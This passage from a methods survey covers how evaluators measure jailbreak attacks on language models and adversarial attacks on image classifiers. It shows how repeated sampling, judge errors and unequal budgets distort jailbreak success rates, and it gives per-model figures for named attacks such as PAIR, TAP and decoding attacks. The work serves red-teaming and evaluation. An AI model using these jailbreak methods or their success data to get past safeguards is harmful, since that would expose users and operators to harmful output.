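Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, came closest to running the missing control. They re-examined a study by Huang and colleagues, which had reported an 89% success rate for an attack that varies the model's decoding settings, which control how randomly it picks words. A rival attack, GCG, had scored 31%. But the decoding attack was counted as breaking a request if any of 392 responses succeeded, while GCG was scored on one response per request. Even a request with a 1% chance of success per response has a 98% chance of at least one success in 392.

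To separate the effects of decoding settings and repetition, Chouldechova and colleagues drew 49 responses to each of 100 requests under each of 49 settings. On the larger of two Llama 2 chat models, the success rate for a single response stayed near 20% except at the most random settings, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 responses rose with randomness. They conclude that the gain came from combining a very random setting with many samples, not from the setting alone.

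This also affects how to choose the configuration for a matched-sample control. Suppose one configuration always breaks the same 20% of requests, and another has a 10% chance of breaking any request on each try. The first breaks more requests on one try, but after 36 tries it has still broken 20%, while the second has broken about 98%. The evaluator should therefore compare configurations over the full number of tries, and score the chosen one on fresh runs to avoid selection bias.

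A simpler baseline is to repeat the original request without any jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 responses from the smaller Llama 2 model to each of 160 requests from another benchmark, and at least one response was successful for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreak methods had reached 88% on the same model, though with a different judge. The 83% is probably too high, because many of the 160 requests aren't clearly harmful. Only one of the ten requests in the political activities category asks for something that would clearly violate the policy it is meant to test. A model has no reason to refuse a harmless request, so after enough tries the evaluator will almost certainly count one of its responses as successful.

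In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 2-7B 50 plainly harmful requests 100 times each, at an ordinary level of randomness. None of the requests succeeded with one response each, but half did with 100, according to a Qwen3 model that scored the responses using written criteria. One author read the responses informally and put the share at about 42%. The most successful of eight jailbreak methods had reached 30% on the same model, with far fewer responses per request.

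#### Rankings that depend on the number of attempts

Nguyen and colleagues also changed the number of attempts for two attacks on Vicuna-7B, again with the Qwen3 judge.

| Attack | Original budget | Success | Changed budget | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepInception | 1 response | 32% | 5 responses | 66% |
| Rewriting | 5 searches, up to 25 responses | 64% | 1 search, up to 5 responses | 16% |

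Rewriting leads by 32 points under the original budgets and trails by 50 under the changed ones. The test shows that a ranking of attacks can depend on budgets that many comparisons leave unequal. It doesn't isolate the effect of the number of responses, because the change also cut rewriting's starting points from five to one. Inconsistent terminology makes unequal budgets easy to miss. Chouldechova and colleagues found that some papers use "Top-1" for the share of requests that any attempt breaks, while others use it for the success rate of the best single attack.

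### How judge errors accumulate

Suppose no attack obtains a harmful response, but the judge wrongly reports success for a share $f$ of responses. If its errors are independent, the chance that it marks a request as broken at least once in $k$ attempts is $1-(1-f)^k$.

| False success rate of the judge | 3 attempts | 9 attempts | 36 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.0% | 8.6% | 30.4% |
| 2% | 5.9% | 16.6% | 51.7% |
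| 12% | 31.9% | 68.4% | 99.0% |

If a judge mistakes 2% of failed attempts for successes, an evaluator who pools 36 attempts per request would report that more than half the requests were broken, even if no attempt succeeded. Nguyen and colleagues give a similar example, in which a 1% error rate over 50 attempts produces a reported success rate of 39.5%.

The 12% in the last row comes from *ATTCK-R* (2026), which compares its judge with human labels on 300 conversations and estimates that the judge wrongly reports success in about 12% of harmless cases and misses about 15% of harmful ones. In an ordinary success rate, these errors partly cancel. If half the responses were harmful, the judge would report $0.5\times0.85+0.5\times0.12=48.5\%$. Pooling removes most of this cancellation, because later attempts can make up for a missed success but not for a false one.

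The table describes the worst case for a given average error rate. Errors that cluster on a few requests add less to the union, and the bijection results suggest that errors do cluster. On both Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.1-8B, 24 configurations had no successes, so the judge flagged none of 2,400 responses from each model. A judge that was wrong 2% of the time on every kind of response would have flagged about 48 per model. A uniform error rate therefore can't explain the union coverage Maple and colleagues measured. The judge could still have made many mistakes on responses from the configurations that produced successes.

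#### Errors that depend on the type of response

Nguyen and colleagues show that such errors can depend strongly on the attack. They ran eight attacks on Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B and scored the responses with keyword matching, a classifier trained on human preferences, and the Qwen3 judge. Keyword matching counts a response as successful if it contains none of the listed refusal phrases. The next table gives mean success rates over the three models.

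| Attack | Keyword matching | Trained classifier | Qwen3 judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resource languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| DeepInception | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| PAP | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Mean of all eight attacks | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

The attack that uses low-resource languages ranks first under two of the methods and last under the third. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 responses that a scoring model had selected from Vicuna and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, which isn't a refusal but doesn't help the attacker.

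The 96.0% is clearly wrong as a measure of harmful answers, but the 2.7% may not be exact either. Nobody checked the Qwen3 judge against independent human labels in this experiment, and two of the attacks used the same model to write prompts or guide the search. The judge is also not always the strictest of the three methods. It reports more successes than the trained classifier for DeepInception and PAP, so no single correction factor would make the methods agree.

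Attacks that draw many samples are especially likely to benefit from false successes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports thousands of human labels for responses to five attack methods. In one comparison, Best-of-N, which samples repeatedly, had the highest success rate before correction for the judge's false successes and the lowest afterwards.

### Bounds for frontier models

Maple and colleagues tested only small open-weight models, with at most 8 billion parameters, because running every configuration on a closed frontier model would have cost too much. Evaluations of frontier models usually report each attack's success rate or an average. When the attacks use the same requests, union coverage must lie between the highest individual success rate and the sum of the individual rates, as with image classifiers.

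Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, ran two attacks, TAP and PAP, on three Anthropic models with the same 7,826 requests. A response counted as harmful only if at least four of five judge models agreed.

| Model | TAP | PAP | Bounds on union coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 8.5% | 3.0% | 8.5% to 11.5% |
| Fable 5 | 5.0% | 0.4% | 5.0% to 5.4% |
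| Fable 5.1 | 8.8% | 7.6% | 8.8% to 16.4% |

These figures are far below the union coverage of the small models, although the attacks, requests and judges were different. Fable 5 has the lowest union coverage of the three for any true values within the bounds. The order of the other two depends on how much the attacks overlap. TAP already tries many prompts for each request, so its success rate is a pooled figure. The attacks on Fable 5.1 used a different attacker model, which may partly explain its higher rates.

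Franco's combined figures of 5.76%, 2.72% and 8.19% are averages over all attempts by both attacks. For each model, the average is lower than the success rate of TAP alone, so it understates what an attacker could achieve even without pooling. The averaged results differ much more in *aiXamine* (2026), which gives Gemini 3 robustness scores of 20, 94.9 and 96.15 out of 100 on three jailbreak tests and an overall score of 70.35, their mean. If the tests used the same requests, a pooled score couldn't exceed 20. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) averages too, over eleven attacks on eight open-weight systems. Unsafe responses rose from 11.08% without an attack to 18.65% under attack. The share of requests that drew an unsafe response under at least one attack must be at least 18.65% and could be much higher.

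The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) counts universal jailbreaks, which are single jailbreaks that succeed on more than 75% of the requests in at least one area of misuse. It lists many for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Universal jailbreaks are the most convenient kind for an attacker, but a model without any could still have a union coverage of 100%. This would happen if a different prompt succeeded on each request, as in Goodfellow's example with one attack for each input.

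### Separating real successes from artefacts

**Matched sample budgets** show how much of the gap comes from extra tries. If the pool contains 36 configurations with one response each, the best configuration should also get 36 responses per request. Nguyen and colleagues recommend giving the unmodified request the same number of tries too. Attacks with the same number of responses can still differ in compute, since some also use other models to write prompts or compute gradients. If the pool's success rate is still clearly higher than both baselines, the configurations are probably complementary.

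**Re-judging the pooled successes** removes some of the original scorer's mistakes. Franco's panel of five judges confirmed 93.8% of the successes that the original scorer flagged for TAP on Fable 5.1, but only 15.5% of those for PAIR on Opus 4.8. The result depends on how many judges must agree. If one vote is enough, the combined success rate is 10.39% for Opus 4.8 and 9.91% for Fable 5.1. If all five must agree, the rates are 1.37% and 4.11%, and the ranking reverses. Accepting a single vote also pools over judges, so a false success from any of the five is counted.

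Running the same judge several times is a weaker check. *The Great Pretender* (2026) proposes counting a success only if several independent calls to the judge all return a harmful verdict. This filters out verdicts that vary by chance, but a judge that consistently misclassifies a translated request as a harmful answer will make the same error each time. Different judges can share such weaknesses. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, people labelled responses that one judge had already rated harmful. On a balanced sample of these responses, four other judges were only slightly better than chance at telling harmful from harmless ones. The preselection makes this harder than judging ordinary responses, but a second judge reviewing pooled successes has the same task.

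**Human checks** are therefore needed to estimate how many successes are real. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) reports a blind human review of 500 responses from tests on a small Qwen model. Only 14% of the successes flagged by the Granite judge were harmful, compared with 79% for the HarmBench judge and 88% where both judges agreed. Of the responses that both judges considered safe, 3% were harmful, so reviewers should also read some responses that no judge flagged. They need to read each response in full, because Franco found that about a fifth of the confirmed successes in a small sample began like refusals or educational answers and then supplied what the request asked for.

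*A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged responses for each request instead of stopping at the first. If each flagged response has a 79% chance of being harmful and the judge's mistakes are independent, the probability that a request is truly broken is 79% with one flagged response and 96% with two. Mistakes on the same request probably aren't independent, so the gain will be smaller in practice. Requests with a single flagged response are still the best place to start a human review. To check the gap alone, reviewers need to read only the flagged responses to requests that the best configuration missed. For PAIR on Mistral-7B, there are 19 such requests.

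Reporting **success as a function of attempts** shows how much an attack's success rate depends on the chosen budget. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) gives two points on this curve for each attack. On Claude Sonnet 4, the Adaptive attack succeeded on 11.93% of requests with one try and on 44% within its full query budget. The success rate of another attack, DSN, rose only from 1.67% to 2%. As with stochastic defenses, the success rate with one try doesn't determine the rate with more tries.

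An evaluator who keeps sampling after the first success can estimate the whole curve from one set of responses. False successes keep the curve rising after the real successes have levelled off, so the evaluator should compare the curves before and after re-judging. If only the curve from before re-judging is still rising at the largest budget, the additional successes are probably judge errors.

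## Reporting pooled results

Readers need the result of each attack on each input to check a pooled figure, extend it or compare it fairly with the figure for another defense. Evaluators should therefore publish these results along with the pooled figure.

### What the table should hold

The following table gives invented results for two defenses, X and Y, on the same 1,000 images at an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255. The bottom row gives the headline figure.

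| Attack | Budget per image | X: robust accuracy | X: images only this attack breaks | Y: robust accuracy | Y: images only this attack breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 run | 88.0% | | 91.0% | |
| APGD with cross-entropy | 100 steps | 55.1% | 0 | 66.0% | 2 |
| Targeted APGD | 9 targets, 100 steps each | 52.4% | 4 | 58.7% | 18 |
| FAB | 9 targets, 100 steps each | 52.9% | 1 | 61.5% | 7 |
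| Square Attack | 5,000 queries | 60.3% | 0 | 57.9% | 64 |
| **Pool** | all of the above | **52.2%** | | **49.6%** | |

The "only this attack" columns give each attack's marginal gain, which comes from the images that no other attack in the pool breaks. These gains don't depend on the order of the attacks, unlike the successes recorded when attacks run in sequence. Measuring them also takes less computation than measuring robust accuracy under each attack separately. An image that two attacks have broken can't count towards any attack's gain, so the evaluator can stop attacking it after the second success.

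The attacks' gains don't add up to the pool's total number of successes. On X they sum to 5, although the attacks together broke 358 images that the model had labelled correctly. If a pool contained two nearly identical versions of PGD, each would have a gain close to zero, but deleting both could lose many successes. Anyone trimming a pool should therefore remove one attack at a time and recompute the gains after each removal.

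Carlini and colleagues ask evaluators to report all attack settings, above all the number of iterations, and how they chose them. For a pool of attacks, the budget also includes restarts, target classes and the stopping rule.

The evaluator should publish the full success table, which lists the result of each attack on each input, along with the altered images. Someone with a new attack can then run it on only the 522 images that no attack on X had broken to update the pooled figure and find the new attack's gain. Running it on the five images that only one attack had broken also updates the other attacks' gains. Measuring robust accuracy under the new attack alone still requires running it on all 880 images that X labels correctly. Anyone extending the pool also needs the model. According to Carlini and colleagues, the team that examined the ICLR 2018 defenses spent five times longer rebuilding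 them than testing their security. For a stochastic defense, the table's cells should hold error counts from fresh runs, and for a language model they should include the result of any second check on the judge.

### What the separate columns can reveal

Square Attack is the weakest attack on X but the strongest on Y, where it breaks 64 images that all three gradient-based attacks miss. This is strong evidence that Y masks its gradients, so Y's pooled robust accuracy is probably still too high. The next step is an adaptive attack on Y.

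*RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, describes an automated version of this check, in which AutoAttack prints a warning if Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks have run. Square Attack runs last, so this drop is also its gain against the full pool. The gain is 6.4 points on Y, which would trigger the warning, and zero on X.

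The per-attack results are useful for diagnosis, but none of them supports a claim that a defense is strong. "Y keeps 66.0% robust accuracy under APGD" is true, but the figure is that high partly because APGD missed adversarial examples that another attack found. Comparing each defense's lowest per-attack accuracy is also misleading here, because Y leads X by 57.9% to 52.4% on that measure but is 2.6 points behind when the attacks are pooled. Putting the pooled row first, or in its own table, makes it harder to quote the wrong number.

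### Comparing defenses fairly

Two pooled figures are comparable only if both evaluations used the same inputs, the same threat model and equally thorough pools of attacks. Small differences in the threat model are easy to overlook. On RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard, seven entries carry a note that they use a perturbation limit of 0.031, about 7.9/255, instead of 8/255.

Extra attacks can lower a defense's robust accuracy but never raise it, so a comparison between defenses depends on how much effort went into attacking each one. In the experiments of Scionis and colleagues, CIFAR-10 models by Xu and colleagues and by Cui and colleagues had 10.9% and 10.8% robust accuracy under the $\ell_1$ norm after 4,000 queries per image, and both had 9.5% after 12,000. An evaluator who spent 12,000 queries per image on one model and 4,000 on the other would have found the less heavily attacked model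 ahead by more than a percentage point. People who design a defense want it to beat older ones, so they may attack the older ones harder than their own.

Equal effort means allowing the same maximum effort for each input, even if the totals differ. AutoAttack skips images it has already broken, so its average under $\ell_\infty$ ranged from 192 to 6,691 queries per image across the 13 models that Scionis and colleagues held out for testing. The evaluations with low averages were just as thorough, and needed fewer queries only because those models broke sooner.

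Running the same attacks on two defenses doesn't always make the comparison fair, because a standard pool can work well on one design and poorly on another. Adding an adaptive attack against only one of them is also unfair, because that defense then faces a stronger test. Carlini and colleagues say that if later work has cut a defense's published accuracy from 99% to 80%, a comparison should use 80%. That is right for an individual defense, since the higher figure is known to be wrong. For a ranking, the evaluator should also try the new attack on the other defenses wherever it applies.

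#### RobustBench's two columns

RobustBench reports two robust accuracies for each model. The AutoAttack column gives the accuracy under the same pool of attacks for every model. The best-known column gives the lowest robust accuracy from AutoAttack or any other evaluation, including adaptive attacks by outsiders, and the leaderboard ranks models by this column. Croce and colleagues also restrict which defenses may enter, so that the common pool is about equally effective on all of them. An eligible model must have useful gradients, always give the same output for the same input, and run no optimization loop when it classifies an image.

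The CIFAR-10 leaderboard for $\ell_\infty$ now has 99 entries, including one undefended model, and none is newer than 2024. The two columns differ for 16 entries. For 11 of these, the difference is at most 0.13 points and comes from adding the MultiTargeted attack to AutoAttack. The other five differ by 0.37 to 11.10 points.

Some of the largest differences occur where researchers added components to an existing robust model. The next table combines entries from the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 leaderboards.

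| Added component | Original model, best known | With component, AutoAttack | With component, best known |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse on WideResNet-94-16, CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse on RaWideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Stable Neural ODE, CIFAR-10 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| MeanSparse on WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

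In all four cases, the added component seemed to help under AutoAttack, but a better attack then lowered the model's accuracy below that of the original model. For MeanSparse, the better attack was APGD with a smooth substitute for the added component's gradient. For the Neural ODE, evaluators also attacked the original model and tested the altered images on the modified one. The 75.28% model would rank first on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard by AutoAttack accuracy, but it ranks second by best-known accuracy. The Neural ODE model falls from fifth to sixteenth.

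AutoAttack's warning applied to only some of these cases. The leaderboard marks the Neural ODE entry and Xiao and colleagues' model as potentially unreliable, but not the MeanSparse entries. Thirty restarts of Square Attack helped to reduce the robust accuracy of Xiao and colleagues' model from 18.50% to 7.40%. The absence of a warning is therefore weak evidence that AutoAttack was sufficient.

RobustBench's best-known column gives the better estimate of any one model's robust accuracy, but its entries reflect different amounts of attack effort. A defense that nobody has attacked individually keeps its AutoAttack score. The column also seems to report the lowest total from separate evaluations, rather than count an image as robust only if it survives all of them. If each evaluator published which images each attack succeeded on, RobustBench could pool the evaluations by image and perhaps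 lower some entries further without running new attacks.

### Sampling error and paired tests

Test images are a sample, and a different sample would give a somewhat different figure. For a robust accuracy $R$ measured on $n$ independent inputs, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{R(1-R)}{n}}$$

At 50% robust accuracy, the standard error is 5 percentage points for 100 inputs, 1.6 for 1,000 and 0.5 for 10,000. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors each way, so a result of 50% on 1,000 images is compatible with about 47% to 53% on new images of the same kind. The interval accounts only for sampling error, and the true value could be far below it if the pool missed adversarial examples.

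The pooled figures for X and Y differ by 2.6 points. If the evaluator had tested them on two separate samples, the standard error of the difference would be 2.2 points, and the lead could easily be chance. On the same images, what matters is how often the two defenses disagree. Let $b$ be the number of images that survive only on X and $c$ the number that survive only on Y. The difference is $(b-c)/n$, and its standard error is approximately

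$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{(b+c)-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

Images that survive on both defenses, or on neither, cancel out of the difference in robust accuracy. If 63 images survive only on X and 37 only on Y, the standard error of the difference is 1.0 point, less than half what it would be for separate samples. If the defenses were equally robust, each of the 100 disagreements would be equally likely to favor X or Y, and a split at least as uneven as 63 to 37 would occur about 1.2% of the time. This calculation is called McNemar's test.

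If survival on X were independent of survival on Y, we would expect about 263 and 237 images instead. The difference would still be 26 images, but the standard error would rise to 2.2 points, the same as without pairing. In practice, some images are hard for most models, so pairing usually lowers the standard error. The percentages alone don't determine $b$ and $c$, which is another reason to publish the success table.

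The same reasoning applies at the top of the leaderboard, where the WideResNet-94-16 has 73.71% robust accuracy without MeanSparse and 73.10% with it, a difference of 61 images in 10,000. If the two figures came from separate samples, they would be one standard error apart. But the models share nearly all their weights and probably agree on most images. If they disagreed on 500 images, the difference would be 2.7 standard errors.

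### Pooling across threat models

An attacker may not be limited to one kind of change. Suppose the threat model allows any change within an $\ell_1$ limit of 12, an $\ell_2$ limit of 0.5 or an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255. An input then counts as broken if an attack succeeds within any one of the limits. With $d_p(x)$ for the smallest successful change under norm $p$, the combined robust accuracy is

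$$R_{\text{any}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}\mathbf{1}\{d_1(x)>12,\; d_2(x)>0.5,\; d_\infty(x)>8/255\}$$

It can't exceed the lowest of the three separate figures, and it can be much lower if the norms break different inputs.

Maini and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model for this purpose using their method, multi steepest descent (*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, 2019). The method builds one altered image for training. At each step, it computes a candidate move for every norm, brings each candidate back within that norm's limit, and keeps the one with the highest loss. The next table compares this model with three that other groups trained for a single norm, using the results that Scionis and colleagues obtained with 12,000 queries per image. The last two columns follow from the first three.

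| Model | Trained for | $\ell_1$ | $\ell_2$ | $\ell_\infty$ | Mean | Upper limit on combined accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maini and colleagues | all three | 40.3% | 58.9% | 36.0% | 45.1% | 36.0% |
| Jiang and colleagues | $\ell_1$ | 51.7% | 62.2% | 35.7% | 49.9% | 35.7% |
| Rade and colleagues | $\ell_2$ | 43.6% | 77.1% | 44.0% | 54.9% | 43.6% |
| Gowal and colleagues | $\ell_\infty$ | 7.8% | 62.7% | 66.7% | 45.7% | 7.8% |

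The Gowal model has a slightly better mean than the Maini model, but an attacker who can choose the norm breaks it on at least 92% of the images, so its combined robust accuracy is at most 8%. The Maini model's combined robust accuracy could be anywhere from 0% to 36%. It could be 0% because the shares of images broken under the three norms add up to more than 100%. Scionis and colleagues don't report combined figures, although they could compute them from the distances their attacks return for each image.

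The Rade model does better than the Maini model under all three norms, so training for several norms doesn't guarantee an advantage over a good model trained for one. However, the Rade model also had extra synthetic training images, so this isn't a fair test of the training methods. Maini and colleagues reported 47.0% accuracy for their model against the three norms combined, but the newer results show that it is at most 36.0%. Stronger attacks are the most likely reason for the drop, since the $\ell_\infty$ limit only rose from 0.03 to 8/255, or about 0.0314.

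On ImageNet, a high score under one norm is an equally poor guide to scores under the others. Scionis and colleagues tested ten models there, and the one with the highest $\ell_\infty$ accuracy (54.1%) had only 15.5% accuracy under $\ell_2$.

The combined figure applies to an attacker who picks one type of change for each input. Covering an attacker who mixes types requires a broader threat model. For example, changing every colour value in a CIFAR-10 image by 4/255 uses half the $\ell_\infty$ limit, but the change has an $\ell_1$ size of about 48 and an $\ell_2$ size of about 0.87. Adding a large change to a few pixels then takes the image outside all three limits, so a successful attack with that image wouldn't count.

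#### MultiRobustBench

*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) extended the comparison beyond these norms by testing 16 CIFAR-10 models against nine types of attack, each at 20 strengths. Besides the three norms, the types included colour shifts, small movements of pixels, elastic distortions, changes to JPEG-compressed images, and changes limited by LPIPS, a measure of visual similarity.

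Raw accuracy would mostly reflect how hard each attack is to resist, so they divide it by the accuracy of a small network trained against that specific attack. For a model $h$ and an attack type and strength $P$, their worst-case score is

$$100\times\min_{P}\frac{\text{acc}(h,P)}{\text{acc}^{*}(P)}$$

where $\text{acc}^{*}(P)$ is the specialized network's accuracy. The minimum is outside the average over images, so this worst case is taken per attack, not per input. The benchmark pools by image only within a type. For LPIPS, for instance, an image counts as broken if either of two attacks succeeds.

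The highest average score was 67.76, and the highest worst-case score was 3.30. Since $\text{acc}^{*}(P)$ can't exceed 100%, a worst-case score of 3.30 or less means that at least one attack reduces the model's accuracy to 3.3% or less. An attacker who can choose among all 180 combinations for each image therefore reduces the accuracy of all 16 models to 3.3% or less.

A score pooled across threat models is less informative than it sounds, because it depends on the single hardest combination of attack and strength in the list. In one experiment, Dai and colleagues found that longer training raised the average score but lowered the worst-case score, and that elastic distortions alone caused the decline. A benchmark that left out these distortions, or tested them only at lower strengths, could have led to the opposite conclusion about longer training. Researchers who pool across threat models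 should therefore justify each one as something an attacker could plausibly do, and publish the separate figures next to the combined one.

### What an average over inputs hides

A pooled figure is still an average over inputs. Two models can both have 50% robust accuracy at 8/255 even if the successful attacks need changes of 7/255 on one and only 1/255 on the other. Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, object that 90% robust accuracy gives no information about the inputs that are easiest to attack. They propose an audit that deliberately creates difficult cases.

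The audit borrows the idea of a canary from privacy research, where it means an example planted in the training data to test what a model gives away. Jung and Szyller first train an ordinary reference model and use it to find training images close to a decision boundary. If $m(x)$ is the correct class's score minus that of the runner-up, they choose the images with the lowest values of

$$m(x)-\varepsilon\,\lVert\nabla_x m(x)\rVert_1$$

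which estimates how small an attacker could make that lead within the limit $\varepsilon$. They relabel each chosen image as the runner-up class and train the defense from scratch. Then they check which of the false labels the model has learned, and run 20 steps of PGD to push those images back to their true class.

The next table gives the results for three kinds of adversarial training on CIFAR-10, with canaries as 1% of the training set and a perturbation limit of 8/255.

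| Training method | Attack success on ordinary images | Canaries learned | Learned canaries that return to the true class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 36.82% | 67.40% | 91.10% |
| MART | 35.49% | 80.60% | 88.59% |
| TRADES | 38.65% | 98.00% | 64.29% |

Ordinary attack success is nearly the same for all three methods, but the share of canaries that return varies widely. For the Mądry method, 61.13% of the learned canaries returned at only 4/255. Standard robust accuracy hardly changed when Jung and Szyller added the canaries, so it did not reveal these weak spots.

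The gap between 37% and 91% is hard to interpret, though, because canaries differ from ordinary images. The model has learned a false label for each canary, and the attack restores the true one. The false label may be easy to undo because everything else in the training data contradicts it. A control experiment with TRADES supports this explanation. When Jung and Szyller chose both the images and the false labels at random, the attack still restored the true label for 52% of the learned canaries, compared with a success rate of 39% on ordinary images. The model had learned only 88 canaries in that test, so the 52% has a standard error of about 5 points.

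The ranking of the methods also depends on the denominator. The return rates are 61% for the Mądry method, 71% for MART and 63% for TRADES when calculated as a share of all canaries, including those the model never learned.

Jung and Szyller also ran the audit on two defenses with provable guarantees. For randomized smoothing, the average radius within which the proof holds was 0.449 on ordinary images but only 0.061 on canaries, the difficult images. No attack succeeded within a proven radius.

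The audit can't correct a pooled figure, because it retrains the model on altered data and Jung and Szyller make no claim about average inputs. It tests whether the training method produces models with some predictions that a small change can reverse. For an already trained model, an evaluator can answer part of the objection from the success table without extra computation. If the table includes the smallest successful change for each input, the evaluator can report how many inputs the attacks succeed on at a quarter of the limit. The evaluator can also split the results by class, as Croce and colleagues did for the leaderboard's $\ell_\infty$ models. They found large differences between classes, with an especially steep loss of accuracy on pictures of deer.
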